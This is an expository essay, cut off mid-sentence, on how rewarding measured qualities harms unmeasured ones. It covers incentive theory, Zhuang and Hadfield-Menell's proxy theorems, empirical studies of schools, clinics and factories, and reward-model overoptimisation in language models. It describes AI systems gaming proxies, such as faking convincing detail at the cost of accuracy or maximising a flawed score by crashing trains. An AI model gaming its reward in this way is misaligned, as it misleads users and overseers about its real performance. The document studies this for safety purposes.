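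Feltham and Xie's index for two activities is (d₁y₂ − d₂y₁)², which is zero when the measure weights the activities in the same proportion as the objective does. Schnedler (2003), in *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping For B*, objects that the index depends on the measure's units. Multiplying every score by ten makes the index a hundred times larger, although the employer could cancel the change by dividing the bonus rate by ten. Baker's cosine avoids this problem, but its sign changes when the measure is reversed, even though an employer could use the reversed measure equally well by paying for low scores. Squaring the cosine fixes this smaller problem.

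Schnedler's main result is that a perfectly aligned measure may not be the best one when the worker dislikes risk and some activities are harder than others, even among measures that expose the worker to the same noise. Risk makes strong bonuses expensive, so the employer offers weaker ones and gets less effort than would be ideal. At that low level of effort, the employer gains by shifting some weight towards the easier activity, where a given bonus produces more effort. For example, one of two equally valuable activities might be three times as hard as the other. If twice the worker's risk aversion equals the measure's signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure gives the harder activity half the weight of the easier one. As risk aversion falls towards zero, the best measure approaches the aligned one. According to *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, an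 aligned measure is certain to beat an equally precise misaligned one only if all the activities are equally difficult and do not affect one another.

### Spillovers and a growing budget

Work on a measured quality sometimes directly improves an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang mention reasoning, which can make a language model's answer both more accurate and more coherent. If the reward covers only accuracy, coherence can "free-ride" on the effort put into accuracy.

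Suppose a system answers medical questions and its developers reward completeness, q₁, but not accuracy, q₂. Looking up more facts about a drug also exposes some mistakes, so each unit of effort on completeness does a fifth as much for accuracy as a unit spent on accuracy itself:

q₁ = √e₁ and q₂ = √(e₂ + 0.2e₁).

The true objective is q₁ + q₂. The system begins with a budget of 100, split evenly.

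| Budget and allocation | Completeness | Accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, split evenly | 7.07 | 7.75 | 14.82 |
| 100, only completeness rewarded | 10.00 | 4.47 | 14.47 |
| 400, only completeness rewarded | 20.00 | 8.94 | 28.94 |
| 400, best split for the sum | 16.67 | 13.33 | 30.00 |

With a budget of 100, rewarding only completeness shifts all effort to completeness (e₁), and accuracy falls to 4.47. Accuracy would fall to zero without the spillover from effort on completeness. A spillover can make the drop smaller, but with a fixed budget it can prevent the drop only if a unit of effort on completeness helps accuracy at least as much as a unit spent on accuracy directly.

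Once the budget passes 300, accuracy is above its original level, and at 400 it reaches 8.94. Accuracy and completeness are then both better than before, but the same budget could have produced an accuracy of 13.33 with modestly lower completeness.

The reward determines how the system divides its effort, and its capability determines how much effort it has. A large enough increase in total effort can raise the amount spent on accuracy even when the division is poor, but the division stays poor. With a budget of either 100 or 400, accuracy is about 67 percent of what it would be under the best split, and the gap doubles from 2.2 to 4.4 between the smaller budget and the larger. To detect that the system puts too little effort into accuracy, a developer would have to train the more capable system with a different reward and compare the results.

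### Motivation and habits that do not depend on the reward

An unmeasured quality can also hold up because people would work on it even without incentive pay, like the contractor on a fixed fee. Economic models of a single task usually assume that nobody would. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless when there is only one task, because the amount of work people would do without incentive pay does not affect the best contract. That amount can affect the best contract when there are several tasks.

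Companies may pursue social impact as well as profit, and impact is harder to measure. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that it may be better to appoint a manager who is biased towards impact than to follow the usual advice and appoint one who values the two as investors do. With a biased manager, the company can offer stronger incentives for profit without distorting how the manager allocates resources.

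A manager's bias toward impact and a bonus for profit can cancel out. Suppose investors value profit and impact equally, and a manager divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights on the two goals, as in the earlier square-root examples. A manager who shares the investors' view gives each goal a weight of 1. A bonus that adds 1 to the weight on profit makes the weights 2 and 1, so profit gets four fifths of the effort. A manager who starts with a weight of 2 on impact and 1 on profit would divide effort equally with the same bonus, but would spend four fifths of it on impact without the bonus. The company therefore needs to match the bonus to the bias.

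Whether a language model keeps the habits it had before training depends on how they relate to the reward. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β rises with optimisation pressure. As β rises, the average level of any unmeasured quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that quality and the reward across the answers the model currently gives. Rewarding completeness therefore raises average accuracy if more complete answers tend to be more accurate, and leaves it unchanged if accurate answers are no more or less complete than inaccurate ones.

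The covariance between rewarded and unmeasured qualities can change during training. The first few additions to a short answer about ibuprofen are likely to be well-known facts, but the twentieth may be a guess. Accuracy could therefore improve early in training and decline later under the same reward, so an early check is poor evidence about the final model.

### When a fall is a good trade

In the medical example, suppose the spillover is 0.4 instead of 0.2 and the budget is 100. An even split gives a completeness of 7.07 and an accuracy of 8.37, for a sum of 15.44. Rewarding only completeness raises completeness to 10 and lowers accuracy by about a quarter, to 6.32. But the sum rises to 16.32, the highest any split can achieve.

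With these square-root curves, putting all the effort into completeness is best whenever the spillover is above about 0.38. Accuracy still depends partly on effort spent on it directly, but the best allocation gives it none, so there is no under-investment. It is therefore too strong to say, as Wang and Huang do, that spillovers weaken under-investment but do not eliminate it as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones.

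A fall in an unmeasured quality does not prove distortion. The medical answer, for example, was less brief because it was more complete. The table gives the predictions for each condition on its own.

| Condition | Level of the unmeasured quality | Compared with its best level |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are substitutes | Falls as the reward grows | Usually too low |
| Costs are independent | Stays where it would be without the reward | Too low if more would be worth its cost |
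| Tasks are complements | Rises with the reward | Can still be too low |
| The activities that raise the score also serve the true objective | Receives effort along with the measured qualities | Close to best if the measure weights activities in the right proportion |
| Spillover, fixed budget | Falls, unless the spillover is at least as strong as direct effort | Too low if the best split includes direct effort on it |
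| Spillover, growing budget | Can rise above its old level | The proportional gap can remain |
| Motivation or habit independent of the reward | Keeps some effort | The gap narrows, and can close if the motivation offsets the reward |

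## How large can the loss become if optimisation never stops?

In the examples so far, the loss from neglect had a limit. The unrewarded qualities of the ibuprofen answer, for example, could fall no lower than zero. Some things people care about have no such limit. A household's debts can keep growing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked what happens when a system optimises an incomplete proxy as far as possible, and under what conditions the resulting loss has no limit.

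### Attributes, a constraint and a floor

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that matters to the human. Earlier sections called these attributes quality dimensions. The true objective U(s) is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of them.

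A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C represents the resources the state requires. C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b_i.

The system starts at a feasible state and moves continuously through feasible states. Its proxy score approaches the highest value feasible states allow, or grows without limit if the score has no upper bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route or the algorithm. The system gives no weight to the true objective, which corresponds to λ = 1 in Wang and Huang's model.

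By Theorem 1, if the state converges to some s*, then every omitted attribute k ends at its floor, s*_k = b_k. If one ended above its floor, the system could lower it by a small amount ε without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute by some amount δ. The proxy would then be higher than at s*, so the system would not have settled there.

This argument works only if lowering an omitted attribute always frees something useful. That condition fails in the earlier example, where looking up facts for completeness also exposed mistakes. Once all the effort goes into completeness, making the answer less accurate would free no more effort, so accuracy stays above zero.

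### An example with no limit

Suppose there are two attributes, the true objective is

U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂),

and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. U is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. Extra units of an attribute help less and less when there is already plenty of it, and losing units does more and more harm when there is little. The reward covers only s₁, and the system starts at (−1, 1), with too little of the first attribute and plenty of the second.

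The table shows the system at points along the constraint, where each one-unit gain in s₁ reduces s₂ by one unit. The last two columns give the value of a small increase in each attribute.

| s₁ (the proxy) | s₂ | U | Value of more s₁ | Value of more s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.09 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

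Optimising the reward improves U until s₁ reaches 0. U then falls, returning to its starting value at s₁ = 1 and declining ever faster after that. At s₁ = 10, U is about −22,000. No other route avoids this loss, because the constraint keeps s₂ at or below −s₁.

### The condition behind unlimited loss

Theorem 2 identifies the worlds in which every incomplete proxy can do this. Pick a level of utility u and consider the set

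{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

which contains every state that the resources allow and that is at least as good as u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that this set is compact for every u. For a finite list of attributes, a compact set is one that includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. The continuity of U and C takes care of the edges, so only the second requirement matters here.

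The exponential example meets this condition. If U is at least −20, neither attribute can be lower than about −3, because e³ is about 20. Since the two attributes cannot add up to more than zero, neither can be higher than about 3. All the acceptable states fit inside a triangle. Accepting a lower U makes the triangle larger, but it is still finite.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is equivalent to the following statement. For every level u, however bad, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its J attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that maximising the proxy eventually takes U to u or lower whenever the floor b_k is below B. They call optimisation that takes U this low "u-costly".

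One half of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. If the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor on attribute k permits it, the system can lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, which gives it a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. A system whose score approaches the highest possible value must therefore eventually leave the acceptable states and never return.

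Compactness can be hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i),

which is the true value of slightly more of the attribute per unit of resources it uses. Compactness follows if three things hold:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and approaches zero
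- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute
- ∂C/∂s_i never falls below some fixed positive number η

In the exponential example, ∂C/∂s_i is always 1, so the last two columns of the table are the sensitivities. Their difference is the rate at which U changes as the system moves resources from s₂ to s₁. At the start, each small transfer adds 2.72 to U through s₁ and subtracts 0.37 through s₂, per unit moved. By s₁ = 3, it adds 0.05 and subtracts 20.1.

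### When an incomplete reward keeps helping

If the constraint, starting point and proxy stay the same but the true objective is U = 2s₁ + s₂, then U equals s₁ along the constraint, because s₂ = −s₁ there. U rises from −1 to 0, 1 and 3, and keeps rising for ever. The sensitivities stay at 2 and 1, so giving up one unit of s₂ for one of s₁ is always worthwhile. The set of acceptable states is no longer compact, because (s₁, −s₁) is at least as good as zero for every positive s₁, however large.

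Omissions can still do harm when compactness fails. If the reward in this same world covers s₂ instead of s₁, then U along the constraint equals −s₂, which falls for ever. Compactness makes every omission potentially ruinous, whereas without it the outcome can depend on which attribute the designer left out.

### How a floor limits the loss

In the exponential example, a floor of b on the second attribute stops the system at (−b, b), where U = −e^b − e^(−b). U starts at −3.09 and can reach at most −2.

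| Floor on s₂ | Final state | Final U | Change from the start | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −2.00 | +1.09 | 0 |
| −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | −2.26 | +0.83 | 0.26 |
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| −3 | (3, −3) | −20.1 | −17.0 | 18.1 |
| None | None | Falls without limit | No limit | No limit |

With a floor of −0.5, a designer could let the system run for ever and still be better off than at the start. For U to fall to −100, the floor has to be about −4.6 or lower, so B is roughly −4.6 for that level. The loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result can be arbitrarily large because the floor can be set as low as needed. For a world with given floors, the theorem alone doesn't tell us how large the loss will be.

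The loss is also limited in their example of a content recommender. The constraint caps the sum of the squared attributes, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and would not increase the reward.

### Is compactness the right condition?

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is a poor explanation of why incomplete proxies fail. In his main example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute can fall below zero. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the system started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to predict whether proxy optimisation will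 leave things worse than they are now.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If U never falls below some value, every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 is acceptable at that level. This set has no lower bound, because the definition of compactness ignores the floors, so it is not compact. Yet an incomplete proxy can still lead away from the best state under such a utility function.

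Replacing U with e^U in the exponential example shows this. The new function ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The four states in the first table now score about 0.05, 0.14, 0.05 and almost 0. The system takes the same path and passes the same best point, but no loss can now exceed 0.14. Whether a loss counts as unlimited therefore depends on the scale of the utility function as well as on what happens. Neth shows that changing the unit or zero point, which decision theory normally permits, preserves compactness, but other changes that keep the same ranking may not. Anyone who claims that a loss is arbitrarily large needs a reason to think that the sizes of differences in utility are meaningful.

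Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. With Theorem 1, this implies that a system that settles at the proxy's maximum does not end up in the best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

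In the table of floors, Minimal Balance holds for any floor below 0, and Actual Balance for any floor below −1. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so neither depends on how far apart utilities are.

Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum levels, and Actual Balance states that this is worse than the present, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether Actual Balance is true in a given case. But people can at least discuss that question without mathematics. An answer about ibuprofen with no accuracy at all would surely be worse than today's answer, however complete it was. The argument needs only one omitted attribute to be vital in this way. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. He thinks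 that more papers may be worth some loss of significance per paper, but that no number of papers makes up for minimal significance.

He also defines ideal proxy loss as the shortfall from the best attainable state, and actual proxy loss as the fall from the present state. The last two columns of the table give these figures, but the change from the start has the opposite sign to the actual loss. The ideal loss is the most a designer could gain by measuring and maximising the true objective, so it limits how much effort doing so is worth. That limit is 0.26 with a floor of −0.5 and 18.1 with a floor of −3.

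### Counting every attribute at the wrong rate

A proxy can be simpler than the true objective without omitting anything. Neth calls the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model "subset proxies" and points out that there are other kinds. Someone who does not know how much two attributes matter might add them with equal weight, although the true objective weights them differently. Someone who cares about one attribute might instead reward another that usually accompanies it. Theorem 1 still covers this case if the two attributes compete for resources, because its proof does not require the true objective to rise with the rewarded attribute. Optimisation then drives the omitted attribute, which is the one people care about, to its floor despite the earlier correlation.

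Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that count everything. Their "tradeoff proxies" rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They assume that the feasible states are bounded. For a given value η, they prove in Theorem 6.1 that the following two statements are equivalent:

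- some state s* on the frontier has U(s*) ≤ η
- there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation takes the expected true value to η or lower in the limit, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation

So even the worst point on the frontier is the destination of some proxy that omits nothing.

One of their examples is an AI system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant, with accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose, for illustration, that a is satisfaction and m is meals served, both at least zero, with a² + m² ≤ 100. Every point on the curved edge is on the Pareto frontier. If the owner's true objective is 2a + m, the best state (a, m) is about (8.9, 4.5), worth 22.4. A system that swaps the weights and maximises a + 2m ends at about (4.5, 8.9), worth 17.9 to the owner.

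The worst point on the frontier is (0, 10), where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible but satisfies nobody, for a value of 10. Optimising the proxy m + a³/1000 leads there. The proxy rises with both satisfaction and meals, but when satisfaction is low, a little more adds almost nothing to the score, so the system never gives up meals to gain it. The damage does have a limit. An empty restaurant, with no meals and no satisfaction, would be worth 0, but no tradeoff proxy leads to it, because a higher score is always available. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state also lies on the frontier, which requires an unusual feasible region, such as a tilted rhombus.

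Their theorem does not cover the exponential example, where the feasible region is unbounded, but that example shows why including every attribute in the proxy may not be enough. Suppose the proxy is 2s₁ + s₂, which counts both attributes but trades them at a fixed rate. Along the constraint it equals s₁, so the loss is as unlimited as when the reward ignored s₂. Suppose instead that the proxy is −100e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), which overweights the first attribute a hundredfold but has the same exponential form as U. The system then stops at s₁ = 2.3, where U is −10.1. The very large error in the weights does limited damage here because the proxy drops steeply when the second attribute becomes scarce.

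### Existence is not likelihood

Theorem 6.1 shows that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one. The cubic proxy for the restaurant, for example, gives the least weight to an extra unit of satisfaction when satisfaction is lowest. Few people would choose such a proxy deliberately, although a model trained on examples could in principle learn something like it where the examples are sparse.

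Another result by Cross and colleagues has the same limitation. They imagine a railway junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An AI system assigns the same values to the three safe settings but gives the crash a value of 1. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this system, which would then maximise its score by crashing the trains. For worlds with continuously many states, Cross and colleagues prove that even a very strict test of this kind lets some catastrophic proxy through. They build the proxy by adding a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state, and they acknowledge that it is not a natural function. Such a proxy scores a state wrongly rather than omitting a dimension.

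To estimate how likely such a proxy is, rather than only show that one exists, researchers would need a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, because some evidence suggests that machine learning does too. But a function's simplicity depends on the formal language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make any particular function's probability as large or as small as one likes. They conclude that an estimate would need a stronger assumption about the training process.

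### What the limits imply for a finite run

Real developers eventually stop optimising. The theorems give no rate of convergence, as Neth emphasises, so we can't tell from them how long the useful period lasts. A system could take a thousand steps or a billion to reach the turning point at s₁ = 0. If it stops at s₁ = 0.5, the second attribute is lower than it should be, but U is −2.26, well above its starting value.

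For a short run, the sensitivities at the starting point are more informative than the limit. Rewarding s₁ helps from (−1, 1), because the first attribute is then worth more per unit of resources than the second, but it does harm immediately from (1, −1). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar local guarantee and base one of their remedies on it, but they have to assume that the system wastes nothing. Without that assumption, a system could destroy a great deal of s₂ for a tiny gain in s₁, so even a very short run could be harmful.

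If a language model's answers have a maximum length, the loss from a single answer can't be unlimited, because there are only finitely many possible answers and one of them is the worst. The loss from that answer may still be unacceptable, for example if it confidently recommends a dangerous dose.

Neth expects proxy failure to matter more for AI than for individual people, because developers already apply a great deal of optimisation pressure and will probably apply more, and because one system may affect very many people. More pressure brings a system closer to the limit, but the theoretical model also assumes that the system can reach any state its resources allow. Changes to a language model's answers usually affect several qualities together. A weak model may be unable to make an answer more complete without looking up facts that also make it more accurate. A more capable model may learn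 to produce convincing detail without looking anything up, which lets it trade accuracy for completeness. A proxy that worked well for the weaker model could therefore fail for the stronger one, even with the same reward and amount of training.

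## What has been measured in schools, clinics and factories?

To find out whether a reward harms unrewarded work, researchers have to measure that work separately and estimate what would have happened without the reward. Employers seldom have measurements of unrewarded work, because if they could measure a quality well, they could pay for it. So researchers have hired secret inspectors, searched patients' records and looked at exams that carried no consequences.

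### When unrewarded quality fell

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Chinese factories, in which Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2018) offered workers a bonus for the quantity they produced. Managers could see only quantity, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. The data cover 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

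The effect depended on how workers were already paid. Hong and colleagues found a large rise in output and a sharp fall in quality among workers on a flat wage. Output rose only slightly, and quality did not change, among those whose basic pay was a piece rate (a set amount per item).

A worker on a piece rate already has a reason to hurry, so a further bonus for quantity changes the balance between speed and care less than it does for a worker on a flat wage. Piece-rate workers may have sacrificed quality before the experiment began, so the lack of an effect in this group doesn't show that they protect it. Checking this would require a comparison with the same workers on a flat wage. With 126 workers spread over two pay systems, the experiment could also have missed a modest fall in quality.

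Something similar happened in US nursing homes when the reward was reputation. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing scores for selected aspects of care, such as the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores improved on the published aspects and deteriorated on the unpublished ones. Customers' choices also began to respond to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality, so they probably shifted staff time to the published aspects.

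Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* compared the pilot states with the rest to see whether nonprofit and for-profit owners responded differently, using data on 5,434 homes. Government inspectors checked about 190 aspects of care in each home, including many that the public scores left out. Nonprofit homes shifted their quality as much as for-profit ones did. Nonprofits that relied more heavily on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects, which is evidence against the view that a charitable mission prevents neglect.

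Inspectors issue a citation only when care falls below a minimum standard, so their records can't show a decline from excellent to adequate. Lu also warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because the published aspects may be the ones that matter most to residents' health. However, other researchers who also used the policy's staggered introduction found that the policy was generally unrelated to quality or to customers' choices, although homes with more local competition improved more than the rest.

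### When unrewarded work improved more slowly

In 2004 the UK began linking up to 25 percent of general practitioners' income to quality targets, at a cost in England of about £1bn a year, according to the trade journal HSJ. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined whether other care suffered, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices. The study followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities. Some involved measurement, such as checking blood pressure, and others involved prescribing.

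Care was already improving before the scheme, so Doran and colleagues projected the trend from the three years up to 2002–03 forward and compared later results with it. The table gives the difference from that projection, in percentage points of eligible patients.

| Activities | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
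| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, the figures for unrewarded care were not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the third year, both unrewarded groups were below the projection, but care had not become worse in absolute terms. Between the first and third years, unrewarded measurement rose by 6.3 points and rewarded measurement by 1.9.

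The estimated harm depends heavily on how the earlier trend is projected. In 2000–01, practices had a blood glucose record for about 25 percent of patients with high blood pressure. That figure reached 46 percent two years later and 78 percent by 2006–07, but the earlier trend implied 91 percent. Nobody knows whether practices would have kept up that pace. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting 2002–03 from the two years before it, and found only small errors. But that test predicted only one year ahead, while the 2006–07 estimates required predicting four years ahead. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it for comparison.

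The timing is also odd if doctors were simply moving time from one task to another. Rewarded care improved most in the first year, when unrewarded care still followed its earlier trend. Unrewarded care fell below that trend only after rewarded care had levelled off. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices may have come to focus on the patients for whom they could earn rewards, a habit that could take a few years to form.

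Teachers in Chicago faced a similar choice between subjects. From 1996–97, the city's schools attached heavy consequences to a reading and mathematics test. Pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score to move up, and a school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils met the national norm in reading. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, estimated the effect by comparing Chicago's scores with their earlier trend and with scores in five other midwestern cities. Relative to those cities, mathematics scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.25. A gain of 0.35 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 64th.

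Science and social studies had no consequences attached. Their scores rose too, but by much less:

| Subject | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.23 |
| Reading | 0.17 |
| Science | 0.08 |
| Social studies | 0.05 |

Pupils with the weakest earlier results gained about 0.08 less in science than the strongest pupils, so they improved little or not at all. Jacob concludes that schools were shifting resources between subjects, particularly for low-achieving pupils. The evidence for this is weaker than for the gains in reading and mathematics, because it compares only two year groups in each of two grades and has no other city as a control. Science scores might have risen faster without the policy, or not at all.

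### When nothing was lost, or everything improved

In *Can you get what you pay for?* (2010), Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal examined a large pay-for-performance scheme for groups of doctors who treated members of a US health insurance plan. They measured how both rewarded and unrewarded care changed after the scheme began, relative to a control group. They found neither a major improvement in quality nor any notable disruption of care.

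This result is reassuring about the scheme but is little evidence for or against the theory. If the money barely changed what doctors did for rewarded care, they had no reason to take time from anything else. The data also came from published performance reports, so the public could still see the unrewarded care, and doctors may have kept up its quality to protect their reputations.

The British scheme changed rewarded care, and some unrewarded care still did better than its earlier trend. The rate at which practices recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis was 11.6 points higher than projected. Practices also did 8.2 points better than projected at avoiding antibiotics for coughs, ear infections and similar illnesses. Doran and colleagues cite earlier research on small groups of patients in which unrewarded care improved for illnesses the scheme covered, but not for others. One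 possible explanation is that patients who came in for a rewarded check received other care at the same visit.

A bonus can also change what workers believe about their employer. In *Carrots that look like sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) say the evidence is mixed on whether workers neglect unrewarded work, and offer one reason. In their laboratory and field experiments, piece rates could produce more output and higher quality than a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how well the employer can monitor them. An employer who offers a piece rate appears confident of catching shoddy work, so workers take more care.

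That benefit comes from workers' uncertainty about whether anyone is checking quality, and it would probably fade if they learned that nobody was. The Chinese factory workers had the same kind of reward but let quality fall. The results may differ because of what each group already knew about inspection, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

### Diverted effort and altered records

People can also raise a score by changing the records. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets can raise a class's result in a few minutes without taking time from science. The rewarded measure then overstates the improvement, while unrewarded work may lose nothing. Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened. Jacob reports that,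 by their estimate, extra cheating explains only an extremely small part of Chicago's gains.

Schools had legal ways to improve their results too. Placing a weak pupil in special education could keep the pupil's score out of the official figures, and Jacob found that the share of pupils in special education rose by 1 to 3 percentage points by 1998. Schools also held back more children before they reached a grade with a promotion test. In 1997 the number of children repeating second grade doubled, and the numbers repeating fourth, fifth and seventh grade rose by 150 to 200 percent, though from very low levels.

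Much of the British doctors' first-year jump may reflect better record-keeping. Five of the six largest gains came from recording whether patients smoked. Practices may have started asking the question, or started writing down answers they already had. Recording a true answer isn't dishonest, but it doesn't make the patient healthier.

In *Under pressure*, Ody-Brasier studied inaccurate self-reporting by nursing homes after a change in the nursing hours required for each star in a public rating. Homes at risk of losing a star tended to report higher staffing after the change.

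*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on the same industry, reports that homes also improve several core aspects of care markedly during inspections, but nearly all of these improvements disappear as soon as the inspection is over. The ratings still predict which homes are better than others, though they probably exaggerate how good each home is.

### Did the conditions in the theory hold?

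Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the greatest harm when tasks compete for the same time. An hour spent on mathematics can't be spent on science, and a factory worker who hurries has less time for care. Some of the unrewarded medical activities competed much less for time, because six of the ten prescribing measures concerned drugs that doctors should avoid giving, and leaving out a prescription takes hardly any time. The smaller shortfall in unrewarded prescribing is consistent with this, but it may also have occurred because practices had little room to improve. Before the scheme began, they already met four of those six standards for more than 94 percent of patients.

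Chicago is the easiest place to see how well the measure matched the goal, because pupils there also took a state exam that did not affect their promotion or their school's probation. It resembled the city's test in format but put somewhat more weight on problem-solving. If pupils had become better at mathematics and reading in general, their state scores should have jumped along with their city scores. State scores kept rising, but without a comparable jump. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on them.

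Jacob found similar evidence in the city's own test by comparing pupils who took an identical version in different years. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics and by 1.7 points on more complex problems. In reading, the improvement was about the same for every type of question, but it was 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth. Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer, which is a real change in effort but may not mean that they had become better readers.

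In Chicago, stronger pressure to raise scores on the city's test did not clearly lead to larger losses on the state exam. Schools with weak results faced the greatest threat of probation, and their pupils made the largest gains on the city's test. In sixth-grade mathematics, they gained 0.16 standard deviations more than comparable pupils in strong schools. Within Chicago, the weak schools' state scores showed no significant change, while scores in the strongest schools ended up 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations below what earlier trends implied. When Jacob used other Illinois cities as a comparison, the estimated loss for the strongest schools was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Weak schools may have had more unused time to draw on, but his data aren't enough to tell.

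Under the British scheme, a practice earned nothing more for an activity once it reached an upper threshold, and most practices passed the threshold for most rewarded activities in the first year. The cap may be why rewarded care levelled off, and it would have protected unrewarded work from further competition.

### What carries over to a trained model

Workers shift their effort because they expect to gain from it, but training changes a language model directly, without the model needing to expect a gain. The human evidence therefore supports the general prediction that unrewarded qualities can suffer, but its effect sizes can't be applied to language models. For example, the shortfall of 5.6 percentage points in British clinics can't be used to estimate how much accuracy an AI medical assistant would lose.

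Professional norms may explain why doctors kept improving care that earned no bonus, although other national efforts to raise quality were under way at the same time. A model can have similar habits from its earlier training. But further training changes the same parameters that produce those habits, whereas a bonus leaves a doctor's knowledge and values largely intact, at least for a while.

The nursing homes changed their behaviour for an inspection and changed it back afterwards, and a worker might similarly recover when a bonus ends. A model doesn't tire, but it keeps the effects of training after the reward stops, until someone trains it again.

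If earlier training has already pushed a model towards long, complete answers, a developer may find that a further reward for completeness does little additional harm to accuracy, much as in the experiment with piece-rate workers. Comparing the model before and after the further reward would miss any harm the earlier training had done.

Doran and colleagues had no practices outside the scheme for comparison, but developers can copy a model, train the copies on different rewards, and compare the results on qualities that none of the rewards measured.

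## What gives way when a model is trained on learned or human approval?

Developers can rarely write down everything that makes an answer good, so they often train on approval instead. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model on those scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

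A reward learned from people's overall preferences can leave out some qualities of an answer, even though those preferences could in principle reflect all of them. People may give a quality too little weight when they choose between answers, or the reward model may fail to learn what they do care about.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

Having people judge a model's answers at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these choices to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the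 proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in the gold score closely followed one of two formulas:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score
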